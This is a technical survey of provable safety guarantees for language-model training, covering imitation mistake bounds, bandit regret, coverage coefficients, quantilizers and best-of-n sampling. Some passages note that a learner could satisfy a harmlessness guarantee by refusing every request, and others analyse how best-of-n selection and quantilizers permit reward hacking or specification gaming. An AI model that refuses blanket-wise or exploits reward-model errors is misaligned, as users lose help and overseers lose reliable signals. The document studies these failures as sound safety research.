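The weight added in step 4 equals the total weight of the functions that accept the demonstration and not the learner's response. Step 3 removes, among others, all functions that accept the learner's response and not the demonstration. These weigh at least as much, because the learner chose the response with the largest total. The combined weight therefore never rises above its starting value, |R|. The true reward function never drops to zero, and its weight doubles with every mistake. After M mistakes, 2^M ≤ |R|, so

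M ≤ log₂|R|.

With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however long it runs. The proof compares only the learner's response and the demonstrator's in each round, so the bound doesn't depend on how many other responses exist or how many of them are correct.

This bound holds for any sequence of prompts, even one an attacker chooses, so it is much stronger than a bound that holds only on average over a population. But the learner must receive a correct demonstration after every prompt, including the attacker's.

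To get a policy for use without further demonstrations, the developer runs the learner once through the m examples and stores the policy it used at each step. For each new prompt, the system picks one of these m policies at random. If the demonstrations are all correct, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

error rate ≤ (16·ln|R| + 12·ln(2/δ)) / m.

Some methods for this problem still depend on K. Joshi and colleagues estimate that a 2025 algorithm by Moulin and colleagues, which keeps weights on policies instead of reward functions, would need a number of demonstrations proportional to ln K, which is 5,756 for a 500-token response. A 2007 method by Syed and Schapire can be adapted to avoid this dependence, but its error shrinks only as √(ln|R|/m).

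### When the demonstrator is sometimes wrong

A single bad demonstration would make step 3 eliminate the true reward function. The general version of the algorithm therefore reduces weights gradually instead of setting them to zero. Let Δ be the gap between the best possible average reward and the demonstrator's. The learner's average reward then falls below the demonstrator's by at most

2·√[6Δ·(8·ln|R| + 6·ln(2/δ)) / m] + (16·ln|R| + 12·ln(2/δ)) / m.

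The square-root term is zero when the demonstrator is perfect, so doubling the data halves the bound. If the demonstrator is imperfect, that term eventually dominates, and halving the bound then takes four times the data.

If harmless responses earn 1, harmful ones earn 0, and every prompt has some harmless response, then Δ is the demonstrator's harm rate. The learner's harm rate is at most Δ plus the expression above. If the demonstrator responds harmfully 1% of the time, this theorem cannot certify a harm rate below 1% for the learner, however much data there is. The developer also needs separate evidence about Δ, such as a test on a sample of the demonstrations.

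Defining the reward purely as harmlessness could also let a learner satisfy its guarantee by refusing every request. Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) prove in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* that a learner can avoid all mistakes from the start exactly when every prompt has a response that all the candidates accept. A refusal probably qualifies under any reasonable definition of harm, so the reward function has to count unhelpful responses as incorrect too.

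### The price of a large reward class

The table applies the bound for a perfect demonstrator, at 95% confidence, to reward classes of different sizes. The two middle rows use adapter sizes from the PAC-Bayes experiments and treat each class as one fixed model plus all adapters of that size.

| Reward class | ln\|R\| | Demonstrations for an error of 10% | Demonstrations for an error of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
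| One million candidates | 13.8 | 2,700 | 270,000 |
| Fixed model with an 80-bit adapter | 55.5 | 9,300 | 930,000 |
| Fixed model with a 7,726-bit adapter | 5,355 | 860,000 | 86 million |
| One billion parameters of 32 bits | 2.2 × 10^10 | 3.5 × 10^12 | 3.5 × 10^14 |

Joshi and colleagues suggest thinking of R as all the functions that a transformer can compute with different weights, which corresponds to the last row. With a million demonstrations, the upper bound on the error rate would then be about 355,000, which is vacuous. Even without the constant factor of 16, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 10% would take more than 10^11 demonstrations.

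The theorem's bound depends on the size of the reward class instead of the number of responses, which helps little when the reward model is a large neural network. Consider a table that stores one arbitrary 500-token response for each of N prompts. There are K^N such tables, and the logarithm of that number is 5,756·N. The billion-parameter reward class is as large as the class of all such tables for 3.9 million prompts. Maximum likelihood under the demonstrator-class assumption does no better, because a class of billion-parameter policies has the same log-size.

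The 80-bit row looks much more promising. A small change to a fixed model takes few bits to describe, so it adds little to the bound, as in PAC-Bayes bounds with description-length penalties. But this theorem requires the true reward function to be in the class, an assumption that PAC-Bayes bounds don't need. The safety judges that Lamb and colleagues trained with tiny adapters still made frequent errors, which suggests that no function in such a class captures harm exactly. Even where the assumption holds, 3,000 harmless samples from the finished policy would certify the same 0.1% as 930,000 demonstrations.

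The guarantee can fail if the true reward function lies outside the class. Pour and colleagues construct a case with one prompt, three responses and three candidate reward functions, each of which rejects a different response. The set of correct responses may change from round to round, and the learner sees one correct response each time. Over T rounds, an adversary can make the learner's expected number of mistakes at least T/9 higher than the number of rounds in which the best candidate was wrong. In *Partial Feedback Online Learning*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) study a similar model where each hypothesis gives a single response, and find that the excess can grow in proportion to T with just two hypotheses.

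It helps if the learner also finds out whether its own response was correct, but the bound may then depend on K again. With this feedback, Pour and colleagues bound the excess by a term of order √(d·K·T·log T), where d measures the complexity of the class. They don't show that the factor K is necessary. It disappears if the learner sees the complete set of correct responses after each round, but a set of 10^150 responses is too large to write out.

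Pour and colleagues also replace log₂|R| with the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force when the truth is in the class. This number is never greater than log₂|R| and can be finite for an infinite class, so it might be much smaller for a neural network. However, it is hard to calculate because its definition uses a tree with a branch for every possible response at every step.

Computation is also a problem for the learner itself. A direct implementation stores one weight per reward function, which for a billion parameters means 2^(3.2 × 10^10) weights, and step 2 has to search all K responses for the best one. The running time therefore still depends on K, even though the number of demonstrations does not. Joshi and colleagues hope that simplified versions will prove practical, but the theorem would not automatically cover them. It also does not cover the model that ordinary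 supervised fine-tuning produces.

### Returning several responses

The learner needs less data if it may return k responses and succeeds whenever at least one is correct. Joshi and colleagues choose the responses one at a time, each to satisfy as much of the remaining unsatisfied weight as possible. In step 4 they multiply by k + 1 instead of 2. With a perfect demonstrator, this reduces the mistake bound from log₂|R| to log_{k+1}|R|, and they prove that no deterministic learner can do substantially better on every class. A hundred responses per prompt lower the bound by a factor of only 6.7.

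The gain is larger when the demonstrator is imperfect. In September 2026, Chakraborty and Ma, in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, showed that for any k ≥ 2 the best of the learner's k responses falls short of the demonstrator's average reward by at most

(3·ln|R|/ln k + 3·ln(1/δ) + 1) / m,

however bad the demonstrator is. For the 80-bit class, a million demonstrations and a demonstrator who is wrong 1% of the time, the bound on the shortfall is about 0.025% with two responses. The single-response formula gives 1.15%.

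The difference is clear in a small case where a prompt has two possible responses, exactly one of them correct, and the demonstrator gives the correct one 52% of the time. A learner that returns one response must work out which of the two appears more often. It needs on the order of 10,000 demonstrations to come within one percentage point of the demonstrator, while a learner that returns both responses needs none. Chakraborty and Ma prove that the slower rate is unavoidable for single responses in general. They also consider a policy that must match the demonstrator under every reward function in R at once, which would be useful if developers disagreed about what counts as harm. The faster rate still holds under this stricter requirement, but the further benefit of a larger k can disappear.

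The improvement helps safety much less than one would expect from the numbers. In the two-response case, the learner succeeds by always including a wrong response with the correct one. If wrong means harmful, every user receives a harmful response alongside the harmless one. Someone still has to choose between them, as with conformal sets of sampled answers, and Chakraborty and Ma leave open what effect an imperfect checker would have. A checker that reliably recognised harm would also provide the reward signal that this learner lacks.

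## Learning from rewards by trial and error

A learner that imitates demonstrations sees only what an expert did. If it instead receives rewards for its own responses, it learns how good they are and can surpass the expert, but it has to produce the responses first. Developers train many language models this way, using scores from people or programs as rewards.

If the rewards of different responses are unrelated, finding a good one means trying them all, as the √(KT) lower bound for bandits implies. Richer feedback does not remove the problem. *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire, 2024) studies a learner that receives an instruction, responds, and is then told which instruction its response would have suited. For example, a robot sent to the kitchen that ended up in the bedroom would be told "go to the bedroom". The paper proves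 that for every algorithm there is a problem on which its regret is at least √(KT)/8 with probability at least 9%.

### Why d features can replace K responses

The simplest assumption that links the rewards of different responses is that they are linear. A known function φ turns each response y into a list of d numbers, its features, and the average reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(y) = θ₁φ₁(y) + … + θ_dφ_d(y).

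The weights θ are unknown but the same for every response. Suppose d = 2, and a response with features (1, 0) has reward 0.9 while one with features (0, 1) has reward 0.3. Then every response with features (0.5, 0.5) has reward 0.6, even if nobody has tried it. In general, the rewards of d responses with linearly independent feature vectors determine all d weights, and the weights determine the rewards of all K responses.

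Real rewards are noisy, so the learner also has to track its uncertainty. The standard method keeps a matrix Σ, which starts as the identity matrix and gains the term φ(y)φ(y)ᵀ whenever the learner tries a response y. The uncertainty about a response's reward is then c·w(y), where

w(y) = √(φ(y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(y))

and c sets the confidence level. The value of w(y) is small if earlier responses had similar features. In each round, the learner picks the response with the highest estimated reward plus uncertainty. Its upper estimate is at least the true reward of the best response, so the learner loses at most 2c·w(y) in that round.

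A large loss can therefore occur only when the learner tries something unfamiliar, which can't happen often in d dimensions. Each trial multiplies the determinant of Σ by 1 + w(y)². If no feature vector is longer than 1, the determinant after T trials is at most (1 + T/d)^d, so the values of w(y)² add up to at most 2d·ln(1 + T/d). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

regret ≤ 2c·√(2dT·ln(1 + T/d)).

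The factor c grows roughly as √d, because the learner must be confident about d weights at once. The regret is therefore of order d√T, and reaching an average loss of ε takes on the order of d²/ε² trials. Neither quantity depends on K, because the learner estimates d weights rather than K separate rewards.

With 100 features and ε = 0.1, d²/ε² is one million. With 4,096 features, the number Llama 3 8B uses to represent a text internally, it is 1.7 billion.

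### Linear scores, low rank and shared endings

Zhu, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual Bandits with Large Action Spaces*, allow the weights to depend on the context in any way that a regression method, such as a neural network, can learn. Their algorithm, SpannerIGW, explores mainly within a barycentric spanner, a set of d actions whose features can be combined, with bounded coefficients, to give the features of any other action. Its regret is of order

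d·√(T·(E + ln(1/δ))),

where E is the regression method's excess squared error over all T rounds.

In one experiment, Zhu, Foster and colleagues started with 311 actions and added 1,024 copies of one of them. The success rate of SquareCB, an algorithm that treats every action separately, fell from about 12.4% to 8.5%, while SpannerIGW's stayed at about 12.8%. Text also contains many near-copies, because the same answer can be worded in countless ways.

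But linearity fails when harm comes from a combination of features. Suppose the features record whether a cleaning tip uses bleach and whether it uses ammonia. A tip that uses at most one of them is harmless and earns 1, while a tip to mix them earns 0 because the mixture gives off toxic gas. No weighted sum of these two features plus a constant fits all four cases. A third feature for "both" would fix this example, but adding a feature for every possible combination would bring back the original problem. In the extreme case, each response has its own feature and d equals K.

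For learning from hindsight instructions, Misra and colleagues assume that the teacher's behaviour has low rank, meaning that the probability that the teacher matches response y with instruction x is an inner product f(x)ᵀg(y) of two d-dimensional vectors. The learner knows the response features g and has a class F of candidates for f. Their algorithm, LORIL, has regret of order √(T·d·ln(T|F|/δ)), apart from a further logarithm and a term that doesn't depend on F.

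Requests for exact strings break this assumption. There are 10^12 instructions of the form "write the number N" with N below 10^12, and each fits exactly one response. The table of probabilities has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so describing it takes 10^12 features. LORIL's way of exploring can still help where its guarantee doesn't apply. On an image-selection task that did not satisfy the assumption, it had 4.8% less regret than the next best method.

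Shin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment*, study a learner that commits to one token at a time and sees a reward only at the end. They show that assuming linear rewards does not guarantee low regret in this setting. One wrong early token can rule out every good ending without any immediate sign of trouble, and in the worst case regret is almost as large as the number of rounds, T. They therefore also assume that appending the same token to two equally long texts never widens the gap between their rewards.

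Their bound for linear rewards is of order L·√(dT·log T), where L is the maximum length and T is the number of rounds. For a single prompt with rewards that need not be linear, the bound is of order V·L·T^(2/3)·(log T)^(1/3), where V is the vocabulary size. The factor V·L is far smaller than V^L, but with V = 100,000 and L = 500, the second bound still guarantees an average loss of 0.1 only after about 10^28 rounds, ignoring constants.

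Medical advice easily breaks the assumption that the reward gap between two texts shrinks as they share more final tokens. "Take two" and "Take forty" are about equally useless unfinished, but adding "tablets" to each makes one reasonable and the other dangerous. The proofs also assume that the first departure from the best response lowers the reward very little, which is false when the first token is "yes" or "no". Shin and colleagues tested the main assumption on two datasets, weighting every feature equally instead of using a learned reward, and found that it held only on average. The main assumption also implies that always picking the best next token leads to a nearly optimal response, yet random sampling often gives better results in creative writing.

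### When rewards are almost linear

Features from a language model might predict rewards well but not exactly. Suppose the linear formula is off by at most ε for every response. Finding a response whose reward is within a small multiple of ε of the best can then take a number of trials exponential in d, according to a proof cited in *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023). With a number of trials polynomial in d and 1/ε, the achievable loss is of order ε√d. According to *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019), testing about d·log log d well-chosen actions is enough to reach this loss.

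With d = 4,096 features, √d is 64, so a model of the reward that is never wrong by more than 0.01 can still lead the learner to a response that is 0.64 worse than the best, out of a possible 1. A guarantee about rare harm requires a far more accurate approximation than anyone has shown for a language model's features.

### Agents whose actions have lasting effects

A bandit starts afresh after every response, while an agent that edits files or sends emails changes the situation it faces next. Theorists extend the linear argument to such agents using the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013 and Osband and Van Roy adapted to reinforcement learning in 2014. It is the length of the longest possible sequence of informative observations. An observation is informative if two hypotheses that nearly agree on all earlier observations can still clearly disagree about it.

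The dimension of a table of unrelated rewards is its number of entries, which is K for single responses. For a finite list of n hypotheses, the dimension is at most n(n − 1)/2, so with ten hypotheses at most 45 observations can be informative, however many actions there are.

Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, offers a regret bound of this kind for an agent that lives once, without resets. The agent knows which states are rewarding and learns how its actions lead to them. It draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. If it discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, then as γ approaches 1, its average loss per step compared with an agent that knows the truth is at most of order

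τ · D_loc · √[D_RVO · (D_MB + 1) · (1 − γ) · ln(1/(1 − γ))].

D_RVO is a version of the eluder dimension. D_MB describes how fast the number of distinguishable hypotheses grows with precision, and it is zero for a finite list. D_loc is the dimension of the space of predictions that the hypotheses make about a single action. Here 1 − γ corresponds to 1/T in the bandit bounds, so the loss shrinks in the same way. The number of actions does not appear in the bound.

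The remaining factor, τ, measures how much total reward can depend on the starting state. The theorem requires τ to be finite, so it does not cover environments where an action, such as emailing a private key to a stranger, can cause a permanent loss of value. The theorem also holds only on average over the agent's prior beliefs, so the loss can be larger in a world that the agent considered unlikely.

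### The coverage coefficient

The linear bandit algorithm has to find the response with the highest upper estimate, but searching 10^2500 responses is infeasible. Sampling from a language model is a shortcut because it immediately produces sensible responses. Dylan Foster, Zakaria Mhammedi and Dhruv Rohatgi analyze how much this helps in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*.

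They start from a base policy π₀ and look for a policy π that maximises

average reward − β · KL(π, π₀),

where the KL divergence penalises departures from the base policy and β sets the size of the penalty. The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, then Z(x) is at least 1, so no response becomes more than exp(R_max/β) times as likely as before. The coverage coefficient is the largest increase that actually occurs:

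C = max over x and y of π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x).

It is roughly how many responses one must draw from the base policy to get a response typical of the best policy. Like any density ratio for a whole response, it can grow exponentially with length. The table shows how large it is if the best policy makes every token of some response slightly more likely than the base policy does.

| Advantage per token | 50 tokens | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
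|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 140 | 4 × 10^21 |
| 5% | 11 | 4 × 10^10 | 9 × 10^105 |
| 10% | 120 | 5 × 10^20 | 9 × 10^206 |

With rewards between 0 and 1, a coefficient of 4 × 10^10 is possible only if β is at most about 0.041, since a larger β would make exp(1/β) smaller than the coefficient.

Passive methods, which request rewards only for responses that the current model happens to produce, can need at least min{C, exp(R_max/β)} rewards, up to a constant. XPO, an active exploration method from *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024), avoids this by adding a bonus to the training objective that encourages the model to try new kinds of responses. If the best policy has the form above with linear rewards, XPO needs about d²·ln(1/δ)/ε² rewards, whatever the coverage coefficient. In a test on a version of Llama 3 8B, XPO did better on chat benchmarks than the same training without the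 bonus, and about as well as a model trained with four times the data.

An algorithm that uses few rewards still needs a lot of computation, because it must draw many samples. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi derive this trade-off from an example in which one hidden response earns a high reward and the base policy rarely gives it. The learner can either draw about C responses until that one appears or guess the direction of θ, which has exponentially many candidates in d dimensions. When d is at least about 1/β³ and rewards are at most 1, the learner needs at least on the order of min{C, exp(1/(2β))} samples. This is the same lower bound as for passive data collection, apart from a factor of 2 in the exponent. With β = 0.04, the condition on d requires about 15,625 features. With fewer features, the theorem does not rule out a search that needs fewer samples.

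### SpannerSampling

The paper's own algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few rewards and reaches this computational limit up to polynomial factors. It works as follows:

1. For each prompt, draw many pairs of responses from the base policy and compare their features. If a pair differs in a direction that the data so far do not cover well, request rewards for both responses, add the pair to the dataset and move on to the next prompt.
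2. Estimate θ from the differences in reward within the collected pairs.
3. Build a new policy from the base policy by making responses with high estimated rewards more likely. Where the estimate is too uncertain, treat the reward difference as zero.
4. Sample a response from this policy, request rewards for it and for a base response, add both to the data and return to step 2.
5. At the end, use one of the policies from step 3, chosen at random.

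In Step 1, the algorithm can search billions of responses but requests rewards only for those that add information. With only d dimensions, it soon runs out of new directions to learn about.

Step 3 uses rejection sampling. The program draws a response from the base policy, accepts it with a probability proportional to exp(estimated reward/β), and otherwise tries again. This takes about C draws per accepted response. Because the program ignores uncertain rewards, poor estimates don't increase this number.

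Leaving out constants and logarithms, the theorem gives

rewards needed ≈ (R_max²/β) · d² / min{ε, β}

responses sampled ≈ C · (R_max²/β²) · (rewards needed)².

With d = 100, R_max = 1 and β = ε = 0.04, the algorithm needs about six million rewards, which a large company could collect. If C is 4 × 10^10, it also needs about 10^27 sampled responses, more than anyone could generate. Even after training, each response to a user would take about 4 × 10^10 draws from the base policy.

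Changing the training objective does not solve the problem. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi show that, in the worst case, no method that explores only with policies from the linear class, as XPO does, can be efficient in both data and computation. Their proof relies on a standard conjecture in complexity theory and uses features constructed so that finding a useful exploration policy amounts to solving a hard logic problem.

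### Why ordinary training can lose coverage

Developers generally use policy-gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the model to make rewarded responses more likely. These methods learn from whatever the current model produces, so a good base policy helps only while training preserves its strengths. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case where training fails to preserve them. The base policy needs at most six draws on average to give an optimal response. During training, the average reward rises steadily, but the number of draws needed grows exponentially in 1/√ε, where ε is the target loss. Progress then stalls for a correspondingly long time.

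This happens even without sampling noise and with a KL penalty towards the base policy. The penalty has to be weak for the model to improve enough, but a weak penalty takes effect too late to prevent the problem. Huang and colleagues prove that a simple change fixes this for linear policies. The algorithm periodically makes the latest policy the new reference for the penalty, so it can use a strong penalty and still reach the optimum in many short steps.

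Experiments with Qwen models fit the idea that the starting probability matters. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) rewarded the models for producing a particular quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time made no visible progress for 40 steps, then learned to produce it reliably. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned to do so. The experiment included only a few models of different sizes, so it can't locate a threshold, but it shows that training can fail even when the starting probability is far above 1 in 4 × 10^10.

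### From whole responses to tokens

A 5% advantage per token produces a huge coefficient only because the definition multiplies the advantages together. The token-level coefficient is the largest ratio for any single next token, after any beginning. If the advantage is at most 5% at every step, this coefficient is at most 1.05, however long the text is. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi give a second algorithm whose resource needs depend on this number instead of C. It works backwards from the last position, learning how to finish a text before how to begin one, and returns to informative beginnings to try different continuations.

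This requires the stronger assumption that a weighted sum of a half-written text's features predicts how much reward is still attainable. Linear rewards for finished texts do not imply this. A half-written story about a chemist may end harmlessly or with a recipe, and the features would have to reflect both possibilities correctly. The token-level coefficient is also a maximum, so one token that the base policy makes a billion times too unlikely raises it to a billion. The theorem gives only a polynomial bound without specifying the powers, so no one can compute a sample size from it.

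Rewards for unfinished responses also help. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies prompts with one correct response, which a linear rule can identify token by token with a margin γ. If the base policy gives the correct response with probability α, a policy-gradient method needs about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² rewards to reduce the error on such prompts to ε. For α = ε = 1% and γ = 0.1, this is 20,000. But if the base policy does no better on a prompt than choosing tokens at random, 1/α is V^L, and the number of rewards needed again scales with K.

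Checking after every token whether the response is still correct reduces V^L to at most the order of V·L, or from 10^2500 to 50 million. Mathematics and programming sometimes allow such checks. To check for harm, the checker would have to classify a fragment such as "Take forty" without the next word.

### Less dependence on length in the base model

How good is the base policy's coverage in the first place? Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, address this with a less strict measure, the coverage profile. Where the coverage coefficient takes the worst response, the profile asks how often the density ratio is large:

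Cov_N = probability that a response drawn from the data distribution is at least N times as likely there as under the model.

If this probability is small, drawing about N responses from the model and keeping the best one works nearly as well as the data distribution would.

The usual measure of training success, the KL divergence from the data to the model, gives a poor bound on the profile because it adds up over tokens. Chen and colleagues show that it can grow in proportion to length even for a model with a single parameter. The number of draws that it predicts is then exponential in length. By analysing the profile directly, they prove that for linear next-token models trained by maximum likelihood on n texts it is at most of order

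(d/n) · [ln(BL/ln N) + ln(BLn)/ln N],

plus a small confidence term, where B bounds the size of the features. The length L now appears only inside logarithms. With d = 100, B = 1, and n and N both equal to one million, the bound is about 0.05% for 500 tokens and 0.06% for 1,000, ignoring constants.

A biased coin shows why the two measures differ. If it lands heads with probability 0.001, then 500 flips will probably all be tails, and maximum likelihood will assign heads a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, but the profile is only 0.001 because heads is rare.

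In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to length, while the profile did not change with length. During training, the divergence kept falling even when the profile got worse, and the profile predicted success better when many draws were allowed. The theorem covers the model that best fits the data, not the one that ordinary stochastic gradient descent finds. Chen and colleagues prove that a dependence on length can remain for the model found by gradient descent, and that normalising the gradient removes it.

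This result makes it more plausible that a base policy can reproduce the good responses in its training data within a moderate number of draws. It does not reduce the density ratio between the base policy and a better policy whose responses are rare in the data, so the figure of 4 × 10^10 in the example does not change. Good coverage also extends to the harmful text in the training data, as does low next-token loss.

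### From regret to a harm rate

Suppose that the reward is 1 for a harmless response and 0 for a harmful one, and that the base policy responds harmfully with probability h on every prompt. Removing all its harmful responses would give a policy with an average reward of 1 and a KL divergence of ln(1/(1 − h)) from the base policy. The best policy for the penalised objective scores at least as well. A learned policy within ε of the best therefore satisfies

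harm rate ≤ β·ln(1/(1 − h)) + ε.

The coverage coefficient is too small to be an obstacle here. Harmless responses become at most 1/(1 − h) times as likely, so for h = 10% the coefficient is below 1.12. The coefficient can become very large when a high reward also requires something the base policy rarely achieves, such as a correct proof.

The number of labels is a bigger problem. With h = 10%, β = 0.005 and ε = 0.0005, the bound on the harm rate is about 0.1%. For 100 features, the SpannerSampling formula then requires about four billion rewards and 7 × 10^23 sampled responses, before constants and logarithms. A test of the finished policy could certify the same rate if 3,000 sampled responses were all harmless, without assuming that harm is linear in any set of features. Unlike a test, the learning theorem guarantees that training will find a policy this good, but a developer can simply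 train a model and then test it.

The learner can also do harm while it learns. With 100 features, a regret of d√T permits 100,000 harmful responses in the first million rounds. An algorithm that favours responses with uncertain rewards will try unfamiliar ones, and some of those will be dangerous. This matters little if only paid raters see the responses, but much more if the learner is talking to users or controlling real tools.

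Like the earlier guarantees, these bounds depend on accurate labels and hold only on average over prompts. Their weakest part is the assumption of linearity. Linear policies describe a language model in which training changes only the last layer, but developers usually change many more. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi call the extension to nonlinear policies perhaps the most important question they leave open. They expect their results to carry over to classes with a bounded eluder dimension, but are less sure how to treat realistic transformers. No one has shown that harm is linear in a real model's features to the precision that a 0.1% guarantee requires. Checking this on a sample of responses would bound the average error, but the theorems require a bound for every response, including those outside the sample.

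## Keeping a policy close to a trusted one

The guarantees for learning from rewards depend on the rewards having a simple structure, and nobody has shown that harm has such a structure. A developer can avoid this requirement by limiting how far a new policy departs from a trusted one. The developer starts with a base policy that rarely gives harmful responses and ensures that the new policy makes no response much more likely than the base policy does.

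### One inequality for every set of responses

Suppose that, for a prompt x, no response y is more than β times as likely under the new policy π as under the base policy π₀:

π(y | x) ≤ β · π₀(y | x).

Here β is a limit on the density ratio, not the penalty weight of the previous section. Let H be the set of all harmful responses. Adding up the inequality over every response in H gives

π(H | x) ≤ β · π₀(H | x).

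If the new policy gives each response at most β times the probability the base policy gives it, then its harm rate, the total probability of the responses in the harmful set H, is at most β times the base policy's. This holds whether H contains ten responses or 10^1500, because the base policy's probabilities for the responses in H always add up to its harm rate. If every harmful response had the same cap instead, the bound would grow with the size of H.

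The inequality holds for every set of responses, so nobody has to list the harmful ones or define harm in advance. It also holds for each prompt separately, unlike the marginal guarantees of conformal methods. But it limits the new policy's probability of harm only relative to the base policy's. If an attacker finds a prompt that makes the base policy respond harmfully half the time, a limit of β = 2 allows the new policy to do so every time. One later method avoids this by comparing the model with a guide model that ignores the prompt.

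The limit β is also a limit on the coverage coefficient. A large coefficient makes learning expensive, and here it makes the guarantee weak.

### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the q-quantilizer, a policy that makes the best possible use of such a limit. It ranks the base policy's responses by some score, keeps the best ones that together have probability q under the base policy, and samples from those in their original proportions. Suppose the base policy gives four responses, from worst to best, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. A 0.2-quantilizer gives only the last two, with probabilities of 75% and 25%, so each is five times as likely as before.

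In general, no response becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so β = 1/q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the resulting bounds on expected cost, which are 10 times the base policy's for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. With a base harm rate of one in a million and q = 1/1000, the harm rate is at most one in a thousand, which it reaches if every harmful response scores in the top thousandth. If the base harm rate is already one in a thousand, the same q gives a vacuous bound of 1.

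Taylor also proved that, among all policies that keep every density ratio at or below 1/q, the quantilizer has the highest expected score. A policy maximizes its expected score under this limit by giving the best response as much probability as the limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This uses exactly the top fraction q of the base policy, as the quantilizer does.

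No looser limit would protect against every possible kind of harm. If a policy makes some response t times as likely as the base policy does (a density ratio of t), and that response is the only harmful one, the harm rate is multiplied by t. A policy that always gives the single best-scoring response has a very large density ratio. If the base policy gives that response with probability 2^-500, the ratio is about 3 × 10^150.

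The cost bound holds only if the cost of a response can't be negative, a condition Carey examines in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019). If the score leaves out benefits as well as harms, the two can cancel out in the base policy. A quantilizer might then keep the responses with hidden harms and drop those with hidden benefits, so a low net cost under the base policy doesn't guarantee a low one under the quantilizer. Carey proves that if the hidden part of the reward has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the base policy has any guarantee. A harm rate meets the condition because no response has a negative probability of harm, but a measure such as lives lost minus lives saved doesn't, because it can fall below zero.

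### Best-of-n sampling

An easy way to build a quantilizer is to draw N responses from the base policy, rank them by score, and return one of the top m at random. Each draw has at most a 1/m chance of being returned, so the probability of returning y is at most N · π₀(y | x)/m. With q = m/N, the limit of 1/q times the base probability therefore holds exactly for any N. A small N only makes the average score lower than that of the ideal quantilizer.

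With m = 1 this is best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of n draws. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but best-of-n sampling is common and satisfies the same kind of limit. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive its exact distribution for scores without ties:

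π⁽ⁿ⁾(y | x) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n,

where F(y) is the probability that a base response scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. F(y) and F⁻(y) differ by π₀(y | x), and the n-th powers of two numbers between 0 and 1 differ by at most n times as much as the numbers themselves. The density ratio is therefore at most n.

The policy can return a harmful response only if at least one of the n draws is harmful. With a base harm rate of p₀, its harm rate is therefore at most 1 − (1 − p₀)^n. For p₀ = 10^-6 and n = 1,000, this bound is just under 0.1%.

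Certifying that value of p₀ by the 3/n rule takes three million responses from the base policy, all of them harmless. Certifying 0.1% directly for the best-of-1000 policy requires labeling only 3,000 responses, although generating them also takes three million draws. But a certificate for the base policy covers every way of scoring, including a reward model trained later. It holds even if a hostile model does the ranking, provided that the model picks only from actual base-policy draws.

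The limit does not make the selected responses good. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that when the reward model is imperfect and n is large, best-of-n sampling leads to reward hacking, meaning it selects responses that score well because of the model's errors. The paper also offers an alternative based on rejection sampling, whose performance does not get worse as the number of draws increases. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge responses by how often they win a comparison instead of by their average reward. They find that best-of-n still allows reward hacking, and give a variant that provably eliminates it.

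A quantilizer with the same limit beats the base policy more often than best-of-n does, at least by the score it uses. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n beats the base policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 90.9% for n = 10. If no single response has much probability, a 0.1-quantilizer beats it 95% of the time, because its responses are spread evenly over the top-scoring tenth of the base policy's distribution.

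### Several choices in a row

These bounds cover a single choice. If an agent makes ten choices and samples each from the top tenth of the base policy's distribution at that point, the density ratio of the whole sequence can reach 10^10. Suppose harm occurs only if the agent takes a certain kind of step ten times in a row, and the base policy takes such a step 10% of the time. The base policy then causes harm with probability 10^-10. But if these steps score highest, the quantilizer takes one every time and harm is certain. MIRI's summary reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

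The solution is to treat the whole sequence as one response and quantilize only once. In the example, a 0.1-quantilizer over complete sequences would have a harm rate of at most 10^-9. However, this allows less selection at each step. Keeping the ratio for ten steps below about 1,000 means taking the top half each time instead of the top tenth, and over 500 tokens the ratio per token can average only 1.014. An agent that acts in the real world also can't carry out 1,000 complete sequences and keep the best, so it would need a good simulation.

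*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) gives an algorithm that does the calculation in polynomial time for a Markov decision process with a finite number of states, when the unknown harm takes the form of a penalty attached to each step. Harm that depends on a combination of steps fits this form only if each state records the earlier steps. For a language model, the states are then the unfinished texts, and the running example has about 10^2495 of them.

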